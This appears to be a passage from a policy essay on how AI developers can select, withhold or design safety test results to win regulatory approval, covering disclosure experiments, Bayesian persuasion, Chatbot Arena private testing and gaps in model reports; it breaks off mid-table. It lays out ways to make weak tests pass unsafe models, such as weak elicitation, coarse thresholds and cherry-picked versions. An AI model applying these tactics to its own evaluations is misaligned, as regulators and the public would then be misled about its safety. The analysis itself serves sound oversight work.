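If luck follows a bell curve, more selection always helps a regulator that knows N. With the four grades, more selection eventually destroys all information, because safe and unsafe models all get an A if they have enough tries. A bell-curve score has no maximum, so a safer model can always do better. Many AI safety scores are limited in the same way as the grades. A model cannot refuse more than 100% of harmful requests or score below zero on a test of hacking ability. A regulator that expects selection should therefore prefer tests so demanding that even safe models rarely get the top score.

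The comparison also holds the number of visible results fixed. The best of ten results may be more informative than one random result, but it is at best a partial substitute for all ten, which are at least as informative as any selection from them. Farina and colleagues prove that, for any given number of available results (N), informativeness rises with the number shown (K).

Di Tillio and colleagues nevertheless describe a situation in which an evaluator should allow selection even though it could forbid it. In their example, an undecided evaluator would approve half the time without evidence and half the time after honest testing, so a researcher who has to pay for the tests gains nothing by running them. If the researcher may collect two results and show the better one, the chance of approval rises above one half, and the researcher will pay for testing if it costs less than this gain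 is worth. If the random error in the results follows a bell curve, the evaluator then learns more than it would from one random result, and much more than it would from no testing. This argument is relevant to AI where testing is voluntary. It is weaker where the regulator can require tests, or where the developer would run them anyway to improve its product.

An evaluator that is unsure how large the pool was loses some of the benefit. Di Tillio and colleagues find that it can still do better than with random data, particularly if it was already inclined to refuse. Even an evaluator that doesn't suspect selection sometimes gains, again when luck follows a bell curve and the evaluator was inclined to refuse. In the earlier example with four grades, however, an unsuspecting regulator approves most unsafe models. Before relying on these results, a regulator would need to know that its test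 scores have no maximum that models can reach and that luck follows a bell curve.

### What senders did in the laboratory

Farina and colleagues ran their game with 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The sender saw the color and N balls drawn from the urn, each marked with a grade, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The red urn had the grades of the safe model above, and the yellow urn had those of the unsafe one. The receiver saw only the balls the sender showed and stated a probability that the urn was red. As in the model, senders wanted this probability to be high and receivers wanted it to be accurate. Each student played one role in one treatment for 30 rounds, with changing partners. The six treatments combined a K of 1 or 3 with an N of K, 10 or 50. The analysis uses the last 15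 rounds, after students had time to learn.

When senders had no more balls than they could show, they hid many of them. They showed only 66% of what they could with one ball and 63% with three, though in theory hiding a D makes no difference. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they filled at least 95% of the available slots and chose the good ones. When they could show only one ball, the average grade they showed rose from 2.31 to 3.63 as the number of balls they had went from 1 to 10 (counting an A as 4 and a D or a blank as 1).

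Only about 24% of senders showed their best balls in all of the last 15 rounds, though 56% did so in at least 80% of them. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, even though every grade was true. They made up 9% of senders who could show three of ten balls and 17% of those who could show three of fifty. They made the messages more informative than the theory predicts when senders had many balls to choose from.

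### How far receivers discounted

Receivers understood that they were seeing a selection, but did not correct for it enough. When senders could show only one ball, receivers' average guess after seeing an A fell from 0.82 when N was 1 to 0.64 when N was 50. The guess of 0.82 was exactly right, but the guess of 0.64 should have been about 0.50 if all senders had selected as the theory predicts.

Because some senders held back, Farina and colleagues also calculated the best response to senders' actual behavior. For messages with the same average grade, receivers with K = 1 should have lowered their guesses by 29 percentage points when N rose to 10 and by 26 when it rose to 50, but they lowered them by 19 and 17. With K = 3, they should have lowered them by 31 and 43 points, but they lowered them by 25 and 28. Receivers therefore made roughly four fifths of the necessary correction when K =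 3 and N rose to 10, and roughly two thirds in the other three cases.

The next table compares the informativeness the theory predicts, the informativeness of the senders' messages to someone who interprets them perfectly, and the informativeness the receivers' guesses achieved. The predictions differ slightly from the earlier ones because they use the balls the students actually drew.

| K | N | Theory | Senders' messages | Receivers' guesses |
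|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The theory predicts that receivers will guess better when they see the best three of ten balls than when they see three random balls. Senders' messages contained more information under selection, but receivers' guesses were barely better (0.62 against 0.59), and the difference could be chance. The benefit depends on receivers correcting properly for the selection, so real decision-makers may not get it.

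Receivers were too optimistic in every treatment, by between 5 and 12 percentage points on average. When they saw no ball at all, in the treatments where N equaled K, they overestimated by 10 to 15 points. When they saw a full set of selected balls, they mostly overestimated by 10 to 12 points, but by about 5 when they saw the best three of ten. The two kinds of mistake were similar in size, but selection caused more error overall because receivers encountered it far more often. Farina and colleagues show that both mistakes could arise if some receivers reason correctly while others take what they see at face value and infer nothing from blanks.

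### Too much trust in silence

Earlier experiments had found the mistake about blanks. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a nearly textbook case of unraveling in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. The sender could reveal a secret number from 1 to 5 or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more from high guesses and receivers from accurate ones, so senders should have revealed every number except perhaps 1.

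Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers but often hid lower ones, including some in the middle. According to an earlier version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), hiding them was the right choice, because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. When Jin and colleagues asked players what they expected the other side to do, senders were correct on average, but receivers underestimated how often an unreported number was low. Both groups were students from the same population, and receivers made this mistake even when they had also played as senders.

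Feedback helped if it was immediate, direct and repeated. Receivers who learned the hidden number after every round gradually became more skeptical, and senders eventually moved toward hiding only the worst numbers. When players learned only about overall behavior, or got no immediate feedback, they improved much more slowly. If each player also kept the same role throughout, they showed no statistically significant improvement. A safety regulator usually keeps the same role, and may never learn what a silent developer was hiding.

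### When the sender chooses where to look

In a third experiment, the sender had private information before choosing which evidence to produce. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, had one player try to persuade another to approve a project. In the version called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, each of two bins held 50 balls, all red or all blue with equal probability, and each red ball added a point to the project's value. The sender learned the color of one bin and then chose which bin to reveal. The receiver saw that bin's color and either approved the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points.

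A sender that wants approval should reveal the bin it knows if that bin is red, and otherwise reveal the other bin and hope it is red. Senders did so in 83.9% of cases. This strategy raises the chance of showing red from one half to three quarters, but it lowers the average value of a project that shows red from 75 points to 67. Under this strategy, a project shows blue only when both bins are blue, so it is worth nothing. An AI developer could do the same by privately trying a test, seeing how its model performs, and choosing the official test accordingly.

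When the alternative to approval was worth 70 points, receivers should have approved after red if the sender had no private information and never if it did. They actually approved after red 51% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. Private information should have reduced overall approval from 50% to zero. Instead, adjusted for chance in the colors drawn, approval rose from 29% to 34%, so manipulation helped senders when it would have hurt them had receivers been rational.

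Manipulation left receivers worse off only in this demanding case. When the alternative was worth 10 or 40 points, they did slightly better with manipulation than without it, as the theory predicts, because a blue bin became a very reliable warning. The four grades also showed that selection is more useful to someone who needs a reason to refuse than to someone who needs a reason to approve.

Some receivers played against a computer that always followed the selective strategy. They came closer to the theory, but still approved 46% of the time after red when they should have refused. Uncertainty about the sender's strategy therefore explains only part of the mistake. Telling a regulator how a developer selects its results may help, but would not ensure that the regulator corrects for the selection.

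### Rules about what to show

One common remedy is mandatory disclosure, which Farina and colleagues define as a rule that the sender must show exactly K results. They conclude that the rule changes almost nothing when the sender has far more than K results to choose from, because senders already show K results without it and can still choose which ones. In AI, a required model report with fixed headings could have the same weakness if the developer picks the results under each heading.

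Even when N equals K, so that the rule prevents concealment, its effect is ambiguous. It stops senders from hiding bad results behind a blank, but it also stops deception-averse senders from using a blank to avoid giving a false impression. In a simulation of the treatment with one ball, the rule left informativeness at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and raised it to only 0.34 if they interpreted each grade correctly on average. This is not evidence against a full-disclosure mandate, which would raise K to N by requiring every result. With N fixed, more disclosure helped in theory, and it clearly improved senders' messages and receivers' guesses when N was 10.

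Farina and colleagues discuss reducing selection itself by making the sender report on specified matters, which lowers N, or by requiring more results, which raises K. If the receiver has too little time to read more, the sender could compress the evidence into a standard summary, as nutrition labels do. But a lower N can reduce informativeness, as we saw, and a summary loses detail and needs verification.

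An experiment with AI products suggests that even an incomplete label can help when the sender does not control it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave participants decision tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them low quality. Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well its performance would generalize. Depending on the condition, participants saw neither score, only the accuracy score, or both.

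Seeing accuracy alone helped participants avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling of their number, but it helped less when most systems were bad. Participants who saw both scores avoided bad systems but became too cautious. They delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. This excess caution is the opposite of the mistake made by the optimistic receivers that Farina and colleagues describe.

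The partial label worked because it showed the same kind of information about every system. If each seller had chosen whether to show accuracy or data quality, buyers would have faced the selection problem again.

### From students to regulators

Regulators have more time than these participants had, along with trained staff and, in some cases, legal powers to ask for more information. Once they know N and how safe and unsafe models tend to score, they can calculate the posterior instead of correcting for selection by intuition. Ordinary statistical work could therefore close much of the gap between senders' messages and receivers' guesses.

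In other ways, the receivers' task in the laboratory was easier than a regulator's. Farina and colleagues told receivers exactly how many balls the sender had and how common each grade was in each urn. After every round, receivers saw the urn's true color and all the balls the sender could have shown. An AI regulator has at best rough estimates of these probabilities and often does not know how many results the developer had to choose from. It may take years to learn whether a model it allowed was dangerous, and it may never learn this about a model it refused. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on feedback, so we should not assume that years on the job would teach a regulator the right amount of skepticism.

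There is less direct evidence on experts, and it is mixed. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions when an AI assistant's signal was certain but failed to update their views when it was uncertain. In another study, endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgment much as a rational calculation would recommend. But neither group faced an adviser that chose its evidence to get a particular answer. The experiments are better evidence of which way regulators are likely to err than of how far.

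Expertise also cannot recover information that selection has removed. When a fully strategic sender can report only one of fifty results, the message has an informativeness of 0.05, even for a perfect statistician. The messages the students received were much more informative, at 0.38, only because some senders did not select their results as strategically as they could have.

A regulator would be unwise to expect the same restraint from AI developers. When senders could pick the best three of fifty balls, deception-averse senders earned about 14 points (roughly 17 cents) less per round than those who selected freely, whereas a developer may have billions of dollars at stake. But many people take part in a company's decision, and some of them may object to a misleading selection or report it, while a student playing alone is accountable to nobody.

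## What does a developer gain by designing the test itself?

A developer that cannot hide or select results can still choose the test. In Bayesian persuasion, it publicly commits to that test and to reporting the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) found that a sender, here the developer, can often gain a lot even under these conditions.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge, who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. But the prosecutor can choose an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60% of defendants are convicted. This happens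 even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

### The developer's best test

In the running example, half of all models are safe, and the regulator approves a model if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. With a perfect test, the regulator would approve only the 50 safe models in every 100. The developer does better with a test that passes every safe model and a quarter of the unsafe ones. Then 62.5 models in every 100 pass, and the regulator approves them all because a model that passes is exactly 80% likely to be safe.

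The regulator gains nothing from this test. Approving a safe model is worth 1 and approving an unsafe one is worth −4, so its payoff per hundred models is 50 − 4 × 12.5 = 0, the same as if it refused every model. A perfect test would have given it 50. The developer cannot loosen the test further, because if 26% of unsafe models passed, the probability that a passing model is safe would fall to 0.794 and the regulator would refuse every model.

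Any test that makes the regulator more confident in some cases must make it less confident in others, because the regulator's posteriors must average to its prior. Here, 62.5% of models get a posterior of 0.8 and 37.5% get a posterior of 0, which averages to 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it.

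The developer therefore tries to spread a fixed amount of confidence over as many approvals as possible. Any confidence above the 0.8 needed for approval is wasted, and so is any confidence the regulator still has in a model it refuses. So the best test for the developer leaves the regulator just confident enough to approve the models that pass and certain that the ones that fail are unsafe.

We can also find the optimum from a graph of the developer's payoff against the regulator's posterior. The payoff is 0 for posteriors below 0.8 and 1 from there on. A string stretched tightly over this graph would rise in a straight line from 0 to the corner at 0.8 and then run flat. This line is the graph's concave envelope, and its height at the prior is the most the developer can get. For a prior *p* below 0.8, that is *p*/0.8, or 62.5% when *p* is 0.5. For a prior above 0.8, the graph touches the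 string, so the developer gains nothing from testing and would rather not risk a bad result. Like unraveling, information design gives a developer a reason to test only if the regulator would otherwise refuse.

The developer gains from designing the test because its payoff jumps when the regulator's confidence reaches 0.8. If the regulator instead relaxed its restrictions in proportion to its confidence, and the developer's payoff rose proportionally, every test would give the developer the same average payoff. Intermediate options, such as a limited release, could therefore reduce the advantage of a carefully placed pass mark, but they would not give the developer a reason to choose an informative test.

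### What the best test looks like in AI

Weak elicitation can produce nearly the same test. Suppose a model is unsafe if it can help someone build a weapon. Every safe model then gets a clean result, because it can't do the task however hard the testers try, while an unsafe model gets one only if the testers fail to draw out its ability. If they fail a quarter of the time, this is the best test for the developer.

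The choice of tasks can have the same effect. The developer can test safeguards with attacks so simple that some models with poor safeguards resist them, or test dangerous capabilities with tasks so difficult that some dangerous models fail.

A third way is to report results coarsely. Suppose a detailed score could rank the 50 unsafe models by how dangerous they are, and the regulator loses 4 for each one it approves. A developer that reports only whether a model's score is below a threshold can set the threshold so that the least dangerous quarter of the unsafe models fall on the same side as the safe ones. The regulator would refuse those models if it saw their scores, but approves them when it can't tell them apart from the safe ones.

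In these examples the regulator knows how weak the test is and is still willing to approve. A regulator that does not know can do much worse. If it believes that a quarter of unsafe models pass when half do, it approves 25 unsafe models in every hundred, and its payoff falls from 0 to −50.

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more information would help the regulator, since it is only just willing to approve. But a developer that expects a further check can design its test around it. Suppose the regulator's own check catches half of the unsafe models that pass the developer's test and never flags a safe one. If the developer doesn't expect the check, the regulator's payoff rises from 0 to 25. If the developer does expect it, it can loosen its test so that half of unsafe models pass. The check removes half of those, so the regulator again approves 62.5 models and its payoff returns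 to 0. This is one argument for evaluators to keep their tests unpredictable.

### If the developer is not bound to its test

Few AI developers are fully bound to run a chosen test and report its result, but the theory requires less commitment than it seems to. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it still holds when the developer can withhold the result, as long as the regulator knows which test the developer chose and can verify any result it reports. As before, the regulator assumes the worst if the developer is silent, so the developer discloses. The developer also has no reason to continue testing after its best test, because a model that passed already has approval and one that failed is certainly unsafe.

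They also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more, so 62.5% is the most that any developer in the running example can get from a regulator that reasons correctly. A developer can exceed this limit only if the regulator misreads the evidence. In the earlier example with four grades, a regulator that ignored selection approved 83 of every 100 models when developers showed the best of ten results.

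If the regulator cannot see which test the developer chose, the outcome depends on what the developer can prove, as Escudé's model of secret learning shows. Suppose a developer can obtain a certificate only if, given everything it has learned, its AI model is at least 60% likely to be safe. If the regulator took the certificate to mean that the AI model was 80% likely to be safe, the developer would secretly switch to a looser test, one that left a passing model only 60% likely to be safe, and would get the certificate for 83% of models instead of 62.5%. So the regulator assumes that a certified model is only 60% likely to be safe, and refuses to approve it.

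Applied to the running example, Escudé's results give the following outcomes for different certificates.

| Lowest probability of safety that the certificate allows | Unsafe models that get approval | All models that get approval | Regulator's payoff per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 56% | 28 |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50 |

A developer that could always prove exactly what it had learned would choose the second row, so full verifiability gives it everything it could get by publicly committing to a test. The regulator does best in the last row, where it gives credit only for conclusive proof of safety and the developer responds by learning the whole truth.

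This is less useful for AI than it sounds, because conclusive proof of safety does not exist and the model assumes that learning takes no resources. The certificate must also reflect everything the developer knows, including the results of any private tests, or the selection problem returns.

### Why unreliable evidence leads to pass/fail tests

*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2023) combines test design with Dye's idea that a sender may have no evidence to disclose. The sender designs a test of quality, which ranges from 0 to 1, but obtains proof of the result only with some probability, which Shishkin calls reliability. An AI developer might lack proof because a test is inconclusive or unfinished when the regulator has to decide. The developer does not know exactly how much quality the regulator requires, but the probability distribution of possible requirements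 has a single peak.

When reliability is low, the sender chooses a test that reveals only whether quality is above or below a pass mark. When reliability is high, it chooses a test that groups the worst models together and the best models together, and gives exact results for those in between.

The developer would hide bad results anyway, so it gains nothing from a test that distinguishes between them. It also prefers a test that gives the best results the same grade. Near the top of the scale, extra confidence wins few further approvals, and sharing a grade with excellent models raises the regulator's opinion of good ones. As evidence becomes less reliable, the regulator has more reason to excuse silence, so the developer hides more. Eventually no results remain between those it hides and those that share the top grade, and the test becomes a simple pass or fail.

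More reliable evidence raises the pass mark if the regulator always sees which test the developer chose, but lowers it if the regulator sees the test only when the developer discloses a result. The mark is always higher in the second case, though the gap shrinks as reliability improves.

To see why the gap arises, suppose all levels of quality are equally likely and proof exists half the time. If the regulator sees the developer raise the pass mark from 0.2 to 0.4, its estimate for a silent developer falls from 0.43 to 0.41, because more silent developers have models that failed. A developer whose choice is visible has to weigh this loss against the higher estimate for a model that passes. If the choice is hidden, the regulator's estimate for a silent developer stays the same when the developer changes the mark, so a stricter test hurts the developer less.

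Visible testing can even leave the regulator worse off. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) studies a sender that pays both to gather evidence and to have it certified, and whose payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate. It finds that the receiver never does better when it can watch the evidence being gathered, and may do worse. Suppose the average model scores 0.5 and a certificate costs 0.1. If the regulator can see that a developer ran no tests, it rates the model at 0.5, so the developer can commit to not learning the score and save the cost of testing. If testing is hidden, the regulator cannot safely give an untested model 0.5, because the developer might have tested it secretly, intending to certify a 0.9 and stay silent about a 0.1.

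This does not justify secrecy in AI testing generally. If the regulator refuses untested models, as in the running example, the developer gains nothing by staying ignorant. The sender in this model also gets only one result, whereas an AI developer that tests in secret can often run many tests and pick the best.

### Who decides when there is enough evidence?

AI testing often proceeds in steps. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) analyze this kind of research in *Research and the Approval Process*. In their model, evidence arrives continuously, and both the developer and the regulator see it. The developer pays for the research and gains from approval whether or not its AI system is safe. It stops the research if the regulator's confidence in the system's safety falls too low. Versions of the model differ in who decides how much confidence is enough for approval.

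Suppose first that the developer has authority, meaning that it can ask for approval once and the regulator must say yes or no on the evidence so far. The developer asks as soon as confidence that the model is safe reaches 0.8. If research and delay cost nothing, it gives up only when the model is almost certainly unsafe. Confidence starts at 0.5 and on average neither rises nor falls, so it reaches 0.8 before 0 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The developer's best test gives the same probability, but here the developer only has to choose when to stop, without designing a test or committing to anything. That choice can influence even a regulator that sees every result.

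In the second case, the regulator can keep asking for more evidence but cannot commit to a standard. Because it does not pay for the research, it always wants more than 0.8. The developer expects this and gives up sooner after bad results. If delay does not harm the regulator, it never stops asking, so the developer does not start the research.

In the third arrangement, the regulator commits to a standard before research begins, as some regulators and journals do with thresholds for statistical significance. It chooses a standard above 0.8 but below what it would demand without commitment, because a more lenient standard encourages the developer to continue its research. Henry and Ottaviani show that this arrangement is never worse for either side than the second. If research and delay cost nothing, the regulator can demand near certainty and learn the truth.

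American drug regulation roughly followed this order. In the early twentieth century, companies took drugs to market when they liked, and doctors judged them on the available evidence. A 1938 law established formal approval, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to ask for more data. Amendments in 1962 strengthened the agency further and led to the modern system, in which the agency can commit to a standard before trials begin. Voluntary AI evaluations are closer to the first stage, since evaluators often have to judge whatever evidence they get.

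### When should the developer have authority?

Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare as the sum of the developer's and the regulator's payoffs. By this measure, the developer should have authority if research is expensive enough. The next table applies their model to the running example, assuming that delay costs nothing and that approval is worth 1 to the developer. The same evidence costs four times as much in the expensive case as in the cheap case, where a developer with authority spends an average of 0.15 on research.

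| Cost of evidence | Who sets the standard | Standard for approval | Developer gives up at | Models approved | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Developer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 57% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cheap | Regulator | 0.98 | 0.20 | 38% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Expensive | Developer | 0.80 | 0.33 | 36% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Expensive | Regulator | 0.87 | 0.41 | 19% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

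When evidence takes few resources to gather, the regulator should set the standard, because a strict standard prevents many bad approvals with only modest drawbacks. When evidence takes many resources to gather, a strict standard makes developers abandon too many models that might have turned out to be safe. The case for letting the developer set the standard is also stronger when delay is very harmful or when the developer benefits greatly from approval.

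For AI, these conditions conflict. Automated tests usually cost little compared with the value of a new model, which favors a regulator that sets the standard. But delay is expensive where products soon go out of date, and a leading developer gains enormously from approval.

We should be cautious about that last condition because it depends on counting a dollar of the developer's profit as equal to a dollar of public benefit. Some of that profit may come from customers who would otherwise have bought a competitor's model, in which case not all of it is a gain to society. The regulator's payoff is zero in both rows where the developer has authority, so someone who cares only about the interests the regulator represents would never prefer to give the developer authority.

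The model also requires the regulator to see how long the research lasted. Henry and Ottaviani note that if the regulator can see this, the developer could observe the results privately and prove them later. When AI testing is hidden, the regulator usually can't see how long it lasted.

### How much control does the developer need?

One objection is that no developer can arrange for exactly a quarter of unsafe models to pass. In the standard example, the prosecutor's best investigation treats identical innocent defendants differently at random. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, in the class of problems it studies, a sender benefits from commitment if and only if its best test randomizes in this way. AI developers would rarely randomize on purpose, but imperfect elicitation already has a random element, and a pass mark can pass some unsafe models and fail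 others without any randomness.

The developer must also know what the regulator wants. As *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out, the basic theory assumes that the sender knows the receiver's payoffs perfectly, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the developer thinks that the approval threshold is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9. If it designs the test for 0.8, it gets approval for 31% of models on average, because half the time the threshold is 0.9 and the regulator refuses them all. If it designs the test for 0.9, it gets approval for 56%. So it chooses the stricter test, and a regulator whose threshold is really 0.8 gets a payoff of 28 per hundred models instead of 0. A regulator could get the same benefit by publicly committing to 0.9, if developers believed it.

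The regulator also gains something when the developer has only crude control over the test. If the developer can only choose whether 10%, 20% or 30% of unsafe models pass, it will choose 20%. The regulator then approves 60 of every 100 models and gets a payoff of 10. So the prediction that the regulator gains exactly nothing is fragile, but the developer still chooses the weakest test that will win approval. The upper limit of 62.5% on approvals also holds, because it applies to every possible test.

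How much each result changes the regulator's confidence also matters. A drug company's single large trial may move that confidence far past the threshold or leave it well short. An AI evaluation can consist of hundreds of small tasks, each of which changes the regulator's confidence only slightly. If those tasks provide reasonably independent evidence, a developer can come close to the theoretical optimum by choosing when to stop, without fine control over the test itself.

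## What does the record show about AI developers' testing and reporting?

In theory, a developer that has many results but can show only a few will show the best ones. It is hard to check whether AI companies do this, because selection leaves no obvious gap in what they report. Outsiders will therefore find more concealment than selection, regardless of which is more common. The best-documented case of selection comes from a public leaderboard, where researchers could observe some of the testing.

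### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let some companies enter several unreleased versions of a model, look at the scores and publish only the version they preferred.

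Singh and colleagues counted the hidden versions by collecting about 5,800 contests from early 2025 and working out which companies had made the anonymous models. Meta had 27 versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 and the startup Reka had one. Academic labs had none, and the researchers suspect the site had told only certain providers about the option.

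Meta tested at least 27 versions on the main leaderboard and could choose to publish the score of only one. The benefit of choosing the best score depends on how much the versions' scores vary. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but two of their figures are hard to reconcile. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87 above it. The standard deviation would then have to be about 65 points for the first figure and about 27 for the second.

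Their trial on the real site fits the smaller figure better. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck alone can move a model several places. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A gap of 38 points is typical if scores have a standard deviation of about 34, in which case the best of 27 versions would score nearly 70 points above the average one. This is a rough estimate from a single pair, but it suggests that the estimate of 100 points from ten versions is too high.

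Some of this gain is legitimate. If a company releases its best-scoring version, users get a model that voters probably preferred, and only the part of the score due to luck is misleading. For 27 identical versions, luck would add about 20 points to the best score, and votes cast after the release should gradually remove those points. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can have valid reasons. The practice is more misleading if the company releases a different model from the one it tested, and Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that the two were the same.

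Meta may have gone further with Llama 4. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the company's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, or standard tests. For example, three versions of a model might each score 80 on a different one of three tests and 70 on the other two, averaging about 73. If a company reported only the best score for each test, readers would wrongly think that one model had scored 80 on all three.

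In November 2024, Cohere staff asked the operators of Chatbot Arena why the site showed their model less often than others. The next month, the operators published a policy committing to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues still found large differences afterwards, with models from Google and OpenAI appearing in up to 34% of a day's contests and Reka's in at most 3.3%. They asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a provider could test at once. Cohere's researchers had an interest in the outcome because Cohere competes with the companies that benefited, but this does not affect the count of Meta's versions.

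It is unclear how common such selection is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's general ability twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers have published results and once from other benchmarks. If developers were tuning their models to the published benchmarks or reporting only flattering scores, the first estimate should be higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison could easily miss a small gain by one company, because it counts a benchmark as published if any leading developer has ever reported a score on it.

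All of this evidence concerns how capable or likable a model is. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer that wanted to appear safe would instead pick the version with the lowest score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a future possibility, and none of the studies described here documents a case of it.

### What model reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies to write STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover, for instance, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how many times they ran the test, how well human experts did, and what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well for a clear account of a poor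 test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, an October 2025 paper by three of the people who wrote STREAM, applied it to three unusually detailed reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts rated most of the tests independently, and the companies could object before the ratings became final. Even with partial compliance counted, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but 8 of 22 for another. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including those on example questions and on the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion.

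The o3 report shows how a missing detail can change a reader's view. It said o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1, so readers could conclude that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have had a ceiling that hid the difference.

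OpenAI probably did not pick the easier version to hide progress. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, and when OpenAI changed the format of another test, it clearly explained the change.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When the reviewers added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Leaving out the experts' scores looks more like inconsistent practice than strategy. It made Gemini look less alarming, which would be a motive for concealment, but it would have hidden little because outsiders could look up the scores. Google DeepMind also reported margins of error that the other two companies left out.

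Haste is another plausible explanation for such gaps. McCaslin and colleagues describe several teams testing a model under intense time pressure, on a schedule tied to its commercial release. There was also no agreed format, because STREAM came out after all three reports. Haste and a lack of standards become less convincing explanations the longer a standard exists and the more often a company leaves out the same item.

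The danger of publishing details explains only some of what developers leave out of their reports. The reviewers gave credit for sensitive details withheld from the public if an independent third party vouched for them. Developers can also black out the sensitive parts of an example question, as OpenAI had done in earlier work. They can usually say which result would have changed their decision without revealing anything dangerous. Companies may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together, but outsiders then cannot tell whether any result would have counted against release.

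These three reports were among the best available. The reviewers note that some other companies had published no report for their flagship models. In a wider sample of 100 model reports, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical information in more than 90%, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. A developer of a small, weak model may have little to say about catastrophic risks, so not all of these gaps are suspicious.

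*Silent Updates*, a 2026 audit, gives a somewhat better picture of large providers. It found that seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results and six compared the safety of successive model versions. Providers averaged 44% on its broader scale for disclosing changes to models, with totals ranging from 8 of 37 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence.

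Developers can also report a test fully but choose a narrow one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the benchmarks used in eleven releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Where developers assessed social bias, they relied only on BBQ, a question-answering test, or on BBQ and one other measure. A shared test prevents companies from choosing whichever test makes them look best, but they all then miss whatever it doesn't measure.

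### Tests before and after safeguards

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards make it refuse. Suppose one model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but its safeguards make it refuse 95% of the time, while another has no safeguards and can complete only 3%. Both score 3%, but if someone gets around the first model's safeguards, it can complete twenty times as many of the tasks as the second. A regulator needs results from a test without safeguards to learn what the model can do, and from one with safeguards to learn how well they work.

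In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what six developers had published.

| Developer and models | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
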